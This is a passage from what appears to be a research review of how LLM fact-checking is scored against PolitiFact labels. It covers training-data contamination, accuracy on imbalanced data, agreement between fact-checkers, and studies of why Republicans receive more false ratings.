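Claude Opus 4.6 with search did best on the main measure, with an error of 0.183. A model would get the same error by completely reversing one verdict in every 22 and matching PolitiFact on the rest. Without search, Claude was much less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro but had a lower error, because Gemini's mistakes were more extreme. Gemini's error was also concentrated on accurate claims, where it was 1.210, compared with 0.049 on the others.

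On VeriTaS, testers must exclude sources published after the claim, which should keep out the fact-check itself. If the date limit worked, the large gains from search are better evidence that models were checking claims than GPT-4o's gain on PolitiFact is. GPT-4o benefited much less here. Its accuracy rose by 14 points, but its error didn't improve. This is consistent with GPT-4o having relied on published verdicts in DeVerna and colleagues' test, but the difference could also come from VeriTaS's different search tool, additional languages, and inclusion of images and videos.

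To measure the effect of memory, Rothermel and colleagues ran the models without search on 2,500 claims, 100 from each of the 25 quarters. Every model did worse on claims from after its own cutoff. The average error rose from about 0.6 to over 0.8, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from about 0.3 to over 0.7. Videos, which are harder to check, have become more common, but error also rose for text-only claims. The exact sizes of these increases are uncertain because the sample is small. For example, only about 230 claims are newer than GPT-5.2's cutoff at the end of August 2025.

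A model's higher scores on claims from before its training cutoff could reflect any relevant knowledge in its training data, including news coverage of the events and PolitiFact's verdicts. The test can't separate these two sources, but either way, scores on old claims overstate how well models would do on new ones.

A claim from after a model's training cutoff may still concern facts from before it. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined four claims from late 2025 on which models showed signs of having seen the answer. One was about a fireworks display in Scarborough, England, that organisers had cancelled in 2022, and another was about Britain's policy on free TV licences, which dates from 2020. A model can legitimately answer such claims from memory, but that doesn't show it can check claims about new events. Older facts like these may partly explain how Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 81% on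 the newest claims without search.

### Accuracy when nine claims in ten are false

VeriTaS needed rewritten claims because fact-checkers' archives contain so few true ones. Researchers who use an archive unaltered have to be careful about which score they report. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) is an example that uses newer models than VeriTaS. The researchers needed a model to score millions of posts on X, so they first tested GPT-5.4 mini on 2,159 claims that PolitiFact had checked between September 2022 and July 2024.

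Of these, 1,958 were false or mostly false and 201 were true or mostly true. (There were no Half True claims, which makes the task easier.) The model gave each claim a score from 0 for not misleading to 1 for extremely misleading, without searching the web, and Chuai and colleagues counted anything above 0.86 as false. It recognized 92.3% of the false claims and 52.2% of the true ones, which gives these counts:

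| | Model: false | Model: true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: false or mostly false | 1,807 | 151 | 1,958 |
| Label: true or mostly true | 96 | 105 | 201 |

The model was right on 1,912 claims (1,807 false and 105 true), or 88.6%. Always answering "false" would have been right on more of them, 1,958, or 90.7%. Of the 256 claims that the model accepted as true, 151 were false according to PolitiFact.

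*Balanced accuracy* avoids this problem by averaging the two recalls: (92.3% + 52.2%) / 2 = 72.3%. A program that gives every claim the same answer always scores 50%, however lopsided the data. Chuai and colleagues also ran the full-sized GPT-5.4. With a cutoff of 0.742, it correctly labeled 90.8% of the false claims and 65.7% of the true ones.

| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
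| Always "false" | 90.7% | 50.0% | 0.476 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.6% | 72.3% | 0.698 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.5% | 78.2% | 0.725 |

Accuracy ranks the three in the opposite order from the other two measures. GPT-5.4 recognized 27 more true claims than the mini model but 29 fewer false ones, so it got two fewer claims right overall. Those 27 are 13% of the true claims, while the 29 are only 1.5% of the false ones.

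Even the better measures somewhat overstate the models' performance. Chuai and colleagues chose each cutoff using the model's scores on these same claims. The mini model needed a high cutoff because it rated nearly every claim as suspect, giving an average score of 0.656 even to claims that PolitiFact had rated True. The claims are also at least a year and a half older than the models, so the training data may well have included PolitiFact's articles about them. Of the tests discussed here that use PolitiFact labels, this one has the newest models, but it can't distinguish checking a claim from recalling a verdict from training data.

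A test can include only false claims. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, on 10 false claims then circulating online for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), and found that they repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. This is a reasonable way to measure how often chatbots spread falsehoods, but a chatbot that denied every claim would get a perfect result.

The mix of claims matters even more when someone uses the model outside the archive. If 100 out of 1,000 posts on a social network were false, and GPT-5.4 mini recognized true and false posts at the same rates as it did PolitiFact's claims, it would flag as false 92 of the false posts and 430 of the 900 true ones. Only about 18% of the flagged posts would be false, compared with 95% of the claims it called false in the PolitiFact test.

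## When two fact-checkers rate the same claim

Testing against PolitiFact's verdicts means treating them as correct. One way to check them is to count how often they match a second organisation's ratings of the same claims. Three studies of US fact-checkers make this kind of comparison, and their headline results range from "little agreement" to one contradiction in 749 claims. The results differ mostly because the researchers defined disagreement differently.

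### PolitiFact and the Washington Post on the 2016 candidates

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker column on statements by the 2016 presidential candidates. According to *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), which reused her data, Lim collected 1,178 fact-checks from PolitiFact and 325 from the Post, and two people read the titles and found 77 statements that both had checked. Those statements account for 154 of the 1,503 articles, which fits Lim's finding that only about one statement in ten had a check from both. PolitiFact had checked 24% of the claims the Post covered, but the Post had checked only 7% of those PolitiFact covered.

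Lim found that the two fact-checkers agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less often on statements in the Half True to Mostly False range. The abstract of her 2017 working paper, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?*, was more negative, reporting "little agreement" and a kappa of 0.52. That kappa was based on about 70 pairs, compared with 77 in the published paper.

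The working paper also said that 14 of 70 statements had received "completely opposite ratings", and this made headlines. Poynter (2017) went through the tables and disagreed. Lim had placed both organisations' ratings on a five-step scale and then cut the scale in two:

| Step | PolitiFact | Washington Post | Side of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | Geppetto Checkmark (true) | true |
| 2 | Mostly True | One Pinocchio | true |
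| 3 | Half True | Two Pinocchios | true |
| 4 | Mostly False | Three Pinocchios | false |
| 5 | False or Pants on Fire | Four Pinocchios | false |

Neither organisation gave a step 1 rating to a statement that the other rated at step 4 or 5. Poynter counted 15 pairs of ratings on opposite sides of the cut, not 14, and seven of these were one step apart. Four of the seven were Mostly False with Two Pinocchios, and three were Half True with Three Pinocchios.

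Angie Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, called the matching "overly rigid". In her view, One Pinocchio could correspond to Mostly True or Half True, and Two Pinocchios to Half True or Mostly False. The Post's definitions support her view, since Two Pinocchios can mean a significant omission with no factual error, which is close to PolitiFact's wording for both Half True and Mostly False. But if each Pinocchio rating can match two PolitiFact ratings, many disagreements will count as agreements only because the matching is looser.

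Holan's objection also doesn't help someone building a dataset with two labels. Researchers who reduce LIAR to true and false usually count Half True as true, as Lim did. An editor can reasonably call Half True and Three Pinocchios a near miss, but in such a dataset the first becomes "true" and the second "false". In the working paper's 71 pairs, replacing PolitiFact's verdict with the Post's would have reversed 15 labels, or 21%.

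### Trump's statements as president

Markowitz and colleagues compared the same two organisations on Donald Trump's statements during his first presidency. Two coders searched the Post's database of his false and misleading claims for 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse. A match needed the same topic, a shared phrase of about two to five words and dates no more than three days apart. The coders found 397 of the statements but not the other 116 (22.6%), even though the Post was trying to list every false or misleading claim Trump made.

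Markowitz and colleagues compared severity on 109 statements that had both a Pinocchio rating and a PolitiFact rating. The correlation was 0.45, so one organisation's ratings account for about 20% of the variation in the other's. Agreement was nearly perfect for Pants on Fire and got steadily worse towards Half True, where the number of Pinocchios looked random. Most disagreements were by one category, and only six were by two.

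One of the larger disagreements was over Trump's remark that he had won awards for environmental protection. The Post gave it Four Pinocchios. PolitiFact rated it Half True because he had once received an award for donating land in New York State after failing to build a golf course there. The two organisations differed over how much credit to give a small element of truth.

The Post's data included only statements with two to four Pinocchios, which leaves out any statement the Post considered accurate. This narrow range alone would lower the correlation. To look for direct conflicts, Markowitz and colleagues searched the database for 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True, and found only one of them. They searched only for exact wording, so they may have missed some. But the Post had listed 77% of the statements PolitiFact faulted, so if it had considered many of these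 64 misleading, the search would probably have found more than one.

They also checked a random sample of 100 PolitiFact items against two other organisations. FactCheck.org had covered 21 of the items and Snopes had covered eight, with no disagreement about whether a claim was true. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if FactCheck.org and PolitiFact disagreed on one claim in ten, a sample of 21 would show no disagreement about 11% of the time.

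In a further test, the four researchers checked ten of Trump's statements without using any published fact-check as a source. All four agreed on eight. On each of the other two, one researcher thought the statement was false but found the evidence too ambiguous to rate it false. This is closer to an independent second opinion than comparing published verdicts. However, both organisations had already faulted statements of this kind, so "false" was the expected answer.

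Markowitz and colleagues repeated the search for Joe Biden's first 100 days as president, when PolitiFact rated 11 of his statements Half True or worse. Six of these were also on the Post's list. The researchers present this as a check for political bias, but it compares which statements the organisations chose, not how they rated them. Eleven statements would also be too few to show a difference between the two presidents.

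### Snopes and PolitiFact on 749 claims

Lee and colleagues could cover far more claims because they used a program to match them. They collected 11,639 fact-checks from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between January 2016 and August 2022. The program represented each claim as a list of word weights, with more weight on words that are rare in the collection (TF-IDF), and counted two claims as a match if their similarity was at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Lim's hand-labelled data, which Lee and colleagues had also used to choose this cutoff, 75% of the program's matches were correct, and it found 69% of the real matches.

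It matched 749 Snopes claims, or 6.4%, to a PolitiFact claim. The agreement rate depends on how one counts:

| How Lee and colleagues compared the ratings | Pairs that agree | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original ratings, with Pants on Fire counted as False | 521 | 69.6% |
| Mostly True merged with True, and Mostly False with False | 556 | 74.2% |
| After reviewing the reasons for each difference | 748 | 99.9% |

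These comparisons, like Lim's, rely on matching the two rating scales. Crowley (2023), PolitiFact's copy chief, wrote an article about the study for Poynter. A reader commented that critics had attacked Lim for directly comparing different rating systems, and that this study had the same problem. The reader has a point, since the two organisations define Mostly False differently.

Two people reviewed only the 228 pairs with different ratings and found that 57 of them, exactly a quarter, weren't about the same claim. Nobody checked the 521 pairs whose ratings agreed. If a quarter of those were also mismatched, as the program's 75% precision would suggest, the agreement rate among real matches would still be about 70%. If none were mismatched, it would be 75%.

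Lee and colleagues then sorted the remaining 171 differences by cause, discussing the ones they disagreed about until they reached a consensus:

| Reason for the different ratings | Pairs | Share of the 228 |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes has more specific ratings | 98 | 43% |
| The fact-checkers focused on different things | 59 | 26% |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 | 25% |
| One checked earlier, when the claim was still unproven | 13 | 6% |
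| Contradiction | 1 | 0.4% |

They conclude that the two organisations agree closely. This is mostly fair for someone who reads both articles, because the articles explain the difference. But a dataset that stores only the claim and the label omits that explanation, and several of these reasons then leave it with two different answers to the same question.

### Which differences remain in the labels

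The 57 mismatched pairs do the least harm. Snopes rated True a claim that five people died during the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and PolitiFact rated False a claim that only one person died that day. The verdicts are consistent, and a dataset that keeps each label with its own claim has no error. A problem arises if someone merges near-duplicates, or if a system copies the verdict of the most similar fact-check, because the two claims share many words but have opposite labels.

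A label mapping can remove many of the 98 differences that come from Snopes's more specific ratings. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023), which pools 35,014 fact-checks from PolitiFact and Snopes, counts Snopes's Miscaptioned and Scam as false, so a photograph that Snopes rated Miscaptioned and PolitiFact rated False is labeled false either way. The mapping also counts Half True and Mixture as false, which makes the two sites consistent but conflicts with the datasets that count Half True as true.

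Differences in what fact-checkers focus on are harder to remove. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise, and both found that congressional salaries hadn't changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim False, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because a 2022 spending bill had increased the budgets for lawmakers' offices. The evidence doesn't settle which verdict is right, because that depends on whether office budgets are considered relevant to a claim about pay. The difference disappears if the dataset has only two labels, but if it has six, a model that answers False is marked correct when the labels come from Snopes and incorrect when they come from PolitiFact.

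At least 24 of the 59 differences of focus are larger than this, because merging neighbouring ratings removed only 35 of the 228 differences. Since Lee and colleagues found only one contradiction, these pairs presumably have a middle rating on one side, such as Mixture and False. Whether both ratings in a pair get the same binary label depends on where the mapping puts the middle rating.

The 13 differences of timing produce the clearest conflict in the data. On 9 April 2021 Snopes rated Unproven a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later PolitiFact rated the same claim False, citing Snopes's article and noting that the claim had been unproven at the time. A dataset with dates could treat both verdicts as correct when they were published, but a dataset without dates has one claim with two labels, which a mapping like Hanselowski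 and colleagues' turns into "not enough information" and "refuted". PolitiFact's burden-of-proof rule may also have contributed, because it allows PolitiFact to rate a claim False on evidence that would lead Snopes to choose Unproven.

The one contradiction concerns Ben Carson, a Republican politician who wrote in 2014 that anyone involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Both organisations checked whether he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True, while PolitiFact thought it could include any American and rated it Mostly False. They agreed on what Carson wrote but interpreted it differently. The disagreement is much like the one over congressional pay, except that here one rating was on the true side of the scale and the other on the false side. The count of one contradiction therefore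 depends heavily on classing the other disputes about interpretation as differences of focus.

### From agreement to an error rate

It's tempting to turn an agreement rate into an error rate for the labels. Suppose there are only two labels and each fact-checker independently gets a fraction *e* of them wrong. They agree when both are right, which has probability (1 − e)², or when both are wrong, which has probability e². If *A* is the agreement rate, then

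A = (1 − e)² + e²

and solving for the error rate gives

e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

For A = 0.742, the square root of 0.484 is 0.696, so e is (1 − 0.696) / 2 = 0.152, or about 15%. Other ways of counting disagreements give very different answers:

| What counts as a disagreement | Agreement | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: different ratings after merging | 74.2% | 15% |
| Lim's working paper: opposite sides of the cut | 78.9% | 12% |
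| Lee and colleagues: timing, contradiction and the 24 or more differences of focus | at most 94.5% | at least 2.8% |
| Lee and colleagues: contradiction only | 99.9% | 0.07% |

The third row leaves out the 57 mismatched pairs, so it uses 38 disagreements among 692 claims. The highest estimate is more than 200 times the lowest. Three of the four rows describe the same pairs of verdicts, so the definition of an error affects the estimate far more than the formula does.

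The formula is only an illustration. The ratings fall into more than two categories, so two fact-checkers can both be wrong and still disagree, or give different ratings that are both defensible. The ratings also aren't independent, because PolitiFact's reporters read earlier fact-checks, as they did with DMX, and may repeat mistakes in them.

Social media data can also count a fact-check as agreeing with itself. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) studied Twitter users who reply to posts with links to fact-checks. When several users replied to the same tweet this way, the linked verdicts agreed 97.9% of the time on average about whether the tweet was misleading, which would imply an error rate of about 1%. But some of those users may have linked to the same article.

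When two fact-checkers choose between two labels, exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate, whether or not their errors are independent. If the 25.8% disagreement in Lee and colleagues' merged ratings consisted entirely of cases where exactly one fact-checker was wrong, the average error rate would be at least 12.9%. The disagreement rate doesn't give a useful upper limit, because both fact-checkers can make the same mistake. If both relied on the same mistaken expert for 5% of their claims and were right about the rest, they would agree on every claim, and the calculated minimum would be zero even though each had an error rate of 5%.

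An error rate of 85% also solves the equation and gives 74.2% agreement, because two raters who are usually wrong can agree as often as two who are usually right. Ruling out the higher error rate requires evidence beyond how often the raters agree.

### What agreement can establish

Political scientists argued over this inference before any of the three studies appeared. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact, and that they rate predictions. They thought these practices assume that facts are unambiguous and not open to genuine political debate.

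Michelle Amazeen, a communication scholar, replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015). She argued that Uscinski and Butler's sample had the same selection problem they criticised, because they drew examples from organisations that don't check facts regularly or consistently. They had also complained that fact-checkers pick and choose claims, and she answered that the purpose is to inform people about particular claims, not to establish who lies most. She also cited her own studies of political advertisements from 2008 and 2012, which had found high consistency between fact-checkers. Poynter notes that she counted all degrees of inaccuracy as the same. She told Poynter that she did so because PolitiFact's and the Post's scales corresponded poorly.

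Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that shared political bias could explain agreement as easily as shared access to the truth. His logic is right, as the example of the mistaken expert shows, but how plausible shared bias is depends on the claim. If two organisations both report that congressional salaries didn't change, they probably agree because the salaries didn't change and anyone can look them up. When the claim is that a policy caused an economic recovery, two newsrooms could easily share an assumption that other informed people reject.

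*Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* (Marietta, Barker and Bowser, 2015) compared PolitiFact, the Post and FactCheck.org on three subjects of this more contested kind: whether climate change exists, how much influence racism has, and what the national debt will lead to. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the three fact-checkers agreed about climate change and disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact had examined racism. Studies that match individual claims leave out subjects that only one fact-checker has examined, because there is no second verdict to compare.

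Later work supports part of Uscinski and Butler's complaint. Nieminen and Sankari (2021), in *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, examined 858 of PolitiFact's fact-checks, 66 from each year between 2007 and 2019. They generally thought PolitiFact did well. But in 279 cases (33%), PolitiFact gave a single rating to a statement containing more than one claim. In 92 cases (11%), it rated a claim they considered uncheckable, such as a vague claim or one about the future. On a subset that both researchers assessed, they agreed closely on whether statements contained multiple claims, but less well on whether claims were checkable.

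Their count of 279 includes cases where PolitiFact quoted several claims but rated only one. PolitiFact's article makes clear which one, but a dataset that stores only the quotation and the rating applies the verdict to all of them. If a politician calls an opponent an ex-convict and an immigrant (Nieminen and Sankari's example), a label of Half True doesn't identify which part is false. Another fact-checker could weigh the two parts differently and reach a different rating from the same evidence.

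The choice of statistic can have a similar effect. *The epistemic status of reproducibility in political fact-checking* (Fernández-Roldán and Teira, 2024) describes two claims by the president of Andalusia that Newtral, a Spanish fact-checker, rated True. Newtral used percentages to check the claim that the region had as many graduates as countries like Germany, but absolute numbers to check the claim that it had created more jobs than any other region. Someone who swapped the two measures could reach different verdicts from correct figures.

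Fernández-Roldán and Teira blame guidelines that leave such choices to the fact-checker's discretion. Strict rules would make verdicts easier to reproduce, but Fernández-Roldán and Teira expect such rules to work only for simple statements with an agreed source of data. This fits Lim's and Markowitz's results, in which the fact-checkers agreed most on the clearest falsehoods. A high agreement rate on those claims is therefore poor evidence of agreement in the middle of the scale.

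They add that reproducibility wouldn't be enough by itself. Some clinical trials have found small benefits from praying for patients, but more trials with the same result wouldn't persuade many scientists, because there is no accepted explanation of how prayer could work. Similarly, a second matching verdict is more convincing when readers can see how the evidence leads to it.

Critics still object to rating claims that evidence can't settle. An opinion article from AEI, a US think tank, disputes PolitiFact's Mostly False rating for Trump's remark that he had stopped six wars. It argues that the rating is only a difference of opinion, because nobody can know what would have happened without him. The argument goes too far if one of the wars was still going on or had never started, since records could show that. For a war that did end, the objection is reasonable, and agreement between two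 fact-checkers about his role wouldn't answer it.

Researchers will have fewer verdicts for new comparisons. Duke Reporters' Lab (2026) counted more than 30 fact-checking projects that stopped publishing in 2025 and 10 that started. The Post abandoned its Fact Checker column after Glenn Kessler took a buyout that July, so researchers can't repeat Lim's or Markowitz's comparison on newer claims.

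## Why Republicans receive more false ratings, and what models learn from it

PolitiFact rates Republicans' statements false far more often than Democrats'. The gap could come from what the politicians say, which statements PolitiFact picks, or how it rates them. Critics most often allege bias against Republicans, and agreement between fact-checkers doesn't rule that out, because they could share the bias. A model trained on the verdicts can learn the gap whatever its cause.

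### The size of the gap

For Smart Politics (2011), the political scientist Eric Ostermeier counted PolitiFact's ratings of current and former officeholders from January 2010 through January 2011:

| Rating | Republicans (191) | Democrats (179) |
|---|---|---|
| Pants on Fire | 23 | 4 |
| False | 51 | 18 |
| Barely True (now Mostly False) | 27 | 22 |
| Half True | 30 | 59 |
| Mostly True | 31 | 48 |
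| True | 29 | 28 |

PolitiFact rated 39% of the Republican statements and 12% of the Democratic ones False or Pants on Fire, its two worst ratings. With Barely True included, the shares are 53% and 25%. Each party got True for about 15% of its statements, but Democrats got many more Mostly True and Half True ratings.

*Media Fact-Checker Says Republicans Lie More* (Center for Media and Public Affairs, 2013) found the same three-to-one ratio in a sample of only 100 PolitiFact fact-checks from early in Barack Obama's second term. According to Poynter, PolitiFact rated 32% of the Republican claims and 11% of the Democratic ones False or Pants on Fire.

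The newest counts come from NewsBusters, a blog of the conservative Media Research Center. Poynter (2018) calls the blog's project on fact-checkers "explicitly partisan", but Poynter owns PolitiFact, so it isn't neutral either. Anyone can check the counts against PolitiFact's site. NewsBusters' *'Nonpartisan'??* reports that from January to May 2025, PolitiFact rated 58 of 68 Republican statements (85%) and 9 of 23 Democratic ones (39%) Mostly False or worse. For the first quarter of 2026, *Zero Lies!* (2026) reports 22 of 32 for Republicans and 0 of 11 for Democrats.

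Donald Trump accounts for some of the gap between the parties. In early 2024 PolitiFact reported that it had rated about 76% of his first 1,000 checked claims Mostly False or worse. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, puts the share at 24% for Obama (143 of 603) and 28% for Hillary Clinton (83 of 301). But Ostermeier found the gap years before Trump ran for president. It also remains in early 2025 without Trump's 24 ratings, all of which were on the false side. Other Republicans had 34 of 44 ratings (77%) on that side.

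### Three explanations that fit the same counts

The Columbia Journalism Review reports that two political scientists drew opposite conclusions from nearly the same ratio. In 2009 John Sides counted a few dozen PolitiFact verdicts on health-care reform and found that Republicans received False or Pants on Fire nearly three times as often as Democrats. He mentioned possible selection bias but concluded that opponents of the reform had been more dishonest than its supporters. The other political scientist, Ostermeier, suspected that PolitiFact was targeting Republicans.

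Three things could explain why Republicans receive more false ratings from PolitiFact, and all three can be true at once. Sides's explanation is that the Republicans PolitiFact covers may say more false things. Ostermeier attributes the difference to how PolitiFact selects statements, which leaves out more of the Republicans' true statements or more of the Democrats' false ones. PolitiFact could also rate comparable statements more harshly when a Republican makes them.

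Suppose each party makes 1,000 statements, of which 200 are false. A fact-checker picks 50 false and 50 true statements from the first party, and 75 false and 25 true from the second. Every rating is correct, but the dataset shows 50% false for the first party and 75% for the second, even though 20% of each party's statements are false.

Now suppose the fact-checker selects at the same rates from both parties, taking 25% of the false statements and 6.25% of the true ones. If the second party makes about 429 false statements, the fact-checker will pick about 107 false and 36 true, so 75% of the party's checked statements will be false. A fact-checker who wants 100 statements from each party will cut those to 75 false and 25 true, the same numbers as before.

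Applying different standards to each party can also produce unequal numbers of false ratings. A fact-checker could pick 50 false and 50 true statements from each party, then wrongly rate 25 of one party's true statements false.

| Cause of the gap | Second party's false statements, out of 1,000 | Picked | Rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 200 | 75 false, 25 true | 75 false, 25 true |
| Accuracy | 429 | 75 false, 25 true | 75 false, 25 true |
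| Standards | 200 | 50 false, 50 true | 75 false, 25 true |

A fact-checker's archive records only the last column, so counting its ratings can't tell these cases apart.

The effect of selection is easiest to calculate with odds, the number of false statements divided by the number of true ones. If all ratings are correct, then

odds in the dataset = odds among all statements × (selection rate of false statements / selection rate of true statements)

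For the selection case, this gives 0.25 × 4 = 1 for the first party and 0.25 × 12 = 3 for the second.

In Ostermeier's table, counting Barely True as false, the odds of a false rating are 101/90 = 1.12 for Republicans and 44/135 = 0.33 for Democrats, a ratio of 3.4. If selection were the only cause, PolitiFact's preference for checking false statements over true ones would have to be 3.4 times as strong for Republicans. If standards were the only cause, about 54 of the 101 false ratings of Republicans would have to be undeserved. Either would be a large bias, but the effects multiply, so a factor of 1.5 from each of the three causes would also give about 3.4.

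MinnPost (2011), responding to Ostermeier, pointed out that proving selection bias would require showing that PolitiFact fixates on Republican claims while ignoring similar Democratic ones, but the archive doesn't include the ignored claims. Even The Federalist's *How PolitiFact Slants Its Truth Ratings Against Republicans* (2016), which argues that PolitiFact is biased, concedes that it is extremely hard to determine which facts PolitiFact declines to check.

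Bill Adair, PolitiFact's founder, said in 2009 that his staff check a statement if they think an official or talk-show host is wrong. Journalists may doubt one party more than the other, but that wouldn't necessarily raise the share of that party's checked statements rated false. A reporter who doubted everything Republicans said would also check more of their true statements, which would lower the share. Selection produces the gap between the parties only if reporters are more likely to pick Republicans' false statements in particular, for instance because they spot errors more easily in arguments they disagree with.

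### Studies of selection and wording

PolitiFact says it more often checks the party in power. Graham (2025), in *When ‘Fact-Checkers’ Are Weaponized Partisan Public Relations*, rejects this as a defense of PolitiFact's 1,124 fact-checks of Trump. Ostermeier's counts partly support the critics. Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress for almost all of the period he studied, but PolitiFact checked the two parties about equally and gave Republicans most of its worst ratings. That doesn't show bias, because politicians in opposition may make wilder claims.

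Another of his comparisons suggests that PolitiFact has no general bias against conservatives. Among 85 statements by ideological groups and people who had never held office, PolitiFact put 50% of the conservative ones and 41% of the liberal ones in its bottom three categories. Liberal statements received the two worst ratings slightly more often, at 31% compared with 29%. If PolitiFact judged conservative arguments more harshly whoever made them, the gap should have been wide here too. The sample is small, though, with only 29 liberal statements.

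In *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* (2024), Greene, Pisharody and colleagues criticize Ostermeier's study and Farnsworth and Lichter's *Partisan Targets of Media Fact-checking* (2019) for covering only officials whom PolitiFact had checked. They counted PolitiFact's checks of every member of Congress from 2018 to 2021, including the many who had none, and found that fame mattered far more than party in how often members were checked. A fifth of the members received 90% of the checks. After adjusting for news coverage, social media activity and other factors, they found that party leaders received about two more checks a year than other members.

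Republicans received an estimated 0.03 more checks a year than comparable Democrats, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.16 more. The average member received only 0.38 checks a year, so the data are consistent with a difference as large as about 40% of that average.

Greene and colleagues conclude that the way PolitiFact selects statements is unlikely to create partisan bias in measures built on its ratings. Their study can't support that conclusion because it examines how often PolitiFact checks a politician, not which statements it picks. In the example above, the fact-checker checks 100 statements from each party, but its choice of statements makes one party look much less accurate. The study does provide evidence against the simpler complaint that PolitiFact checks Republicans in Congress more often because they are Republicans. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that they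 don't test the ratings themselves.

*Politifact Language Audit* (Card, Lin and Smith, 2018) looked for unequal treatment in the wording of about 10,000 PolitiFact articles, mostly from 2010 to 2017. The Knight Foundation funded the audit through a grant to PolitiFact. After removing all quotations, Card and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict the speaker's party from PolitiFact's own words. The model was about 80% accurate, compared with 58% for always guessing Republican, but it relied mostly on names, party labels and ratings. Removing those and other obvious clues lowered its accuracy to 65%.

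The words still associated with articles about Republicans included "claim", "actually" and "however", while those associated with articles about Democrats included "source", "reported" and "statistics". A critic could reasonably find the first set more skeptical. Card and colleagues suggest that these words may only reflect the higher proportion of false ratings, since an article that debunks a statement has to contradict it, using words like "however". Comparing articles with the same rating would help settle this. Articles about the two parties used similar proportions of positive and negative words, and similar amounts of hedging.

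Poynter presented the audit as academic support for PolitiFact's position that it has no political persuasion. But according to a footnote in the audit, the analysis can't determine whether PolitiFact's ratings or its selection of statements are biased.

### Evidence that avoids professional fact-checkers

If journalists' politics explained the whole gap, it should disappear when other people judge. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues tested something close to this in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (2024), which studied 9,000 Twitter users during the 2020 election. Half had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one, according to MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024). The researchers collected trust ratings for 60 news sites from eight professional fact-checkers and, separately,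 from politically balanced groups of laypeople.

With either set of ratings, the Trump group shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites as the Biden group. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. The researchers found similar associations between conservatism and low-quality news in seven other datasets, which together cover 16 countries and the years 2016 to 2023.

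The lay ratings make it hard to attribute the difference in sharing to fact-checkers' politics. PolitiFact's choice of claims doesn't explain the difference either, because the researchers looked at what users shared in the month before the election. But sharing a link to an unreliable site isn't the same as making a false statement. The users weren't politicians, and David Rand, one of the researchers, says they don't represent Americans in general.

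*Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* (2022) covers links shared by politicians. The share of Republicans' links that went to untrustworthy sites rose from 5.9% in 2016–2018 to 11.3% in 2020–2022, while the Democrats' share fell from 0.8% to 0.3%. These links are closer to what PolitiFact rates, but professionals judged the sites, so one can still object that their politics influenced the judgments.

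In *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* (2022), Mosleh and Rand scored users by the PolitiFact records of the public figures they followed. Users who followed people with worse records shared news from sites that politically balanced groups of laypeople judged less reliable. This was still true after adjustment for the users' estimated ideology, so PolitiFact's ratings seem to carry some information beyond which side a politician is on. The evidence is indirect, because it concerns what followers share rather than what the politicians said.

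Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) used Community Notes instead of fact-checkers in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*. Community Notes is a system on X in which users attach corrections to posts and other users rate those corrections. A note counts as helpful only if people who would normally disagree rate it well. The data covers 218,382 English-language notes on posts from January 2023 to June 2024.

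| | Republicans' posts | Democrats' posts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% | 1.50 |
| Proposed notes rated helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% | 1.54 |
| Number of helpful notes | 13,658 | 5,911 | 2.31 |

The overall figure, 2.3 times as many helpful notes for Republicans, is the product of the first two ratios. The first ratio could reflect who writes notes, since Democratic contributors might seek out Republican posts. Renault and colleagues argue that this can't explain the second ratio, because one side's votes aren't enough for a note to be rated helpful. They also found, in a random sample of posts, that Democrats posted more than Republicans, so posting volume doesn't explain the gap.

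The 2.3 figure is somewhat uncertain because it falls to 1.7 or 2.1 when the researchers use only one of their two main methods for identifying users' politics. The share of notes rated helpful also depends on the notes' quality. Only 13 of the 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts were rated helpful, which could mean that his posts were accurate or that his opponents wrote poor notes.

Community Notes also has a selection problem, because volunteers decide which posts to annotate. *Request a Note* (2025) examined 98,685 posts for which X users had requested a note. Requesters more often flagged posts by Democrats, while contributors more often wrote notes on posts by Republicans.

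Mosleh's and Renault's results make it likely that some of the partisan gap in PolitiFact's ratings reflects a real difference in accuracy. They can't show how much, because both studies cover social media users, while most of the statements PolitiFact rates come from politicians. They also don't rule out that PolitiFact selects statements unevenly or rates Republicans too harshly.

### Party and speaker as shortcuts

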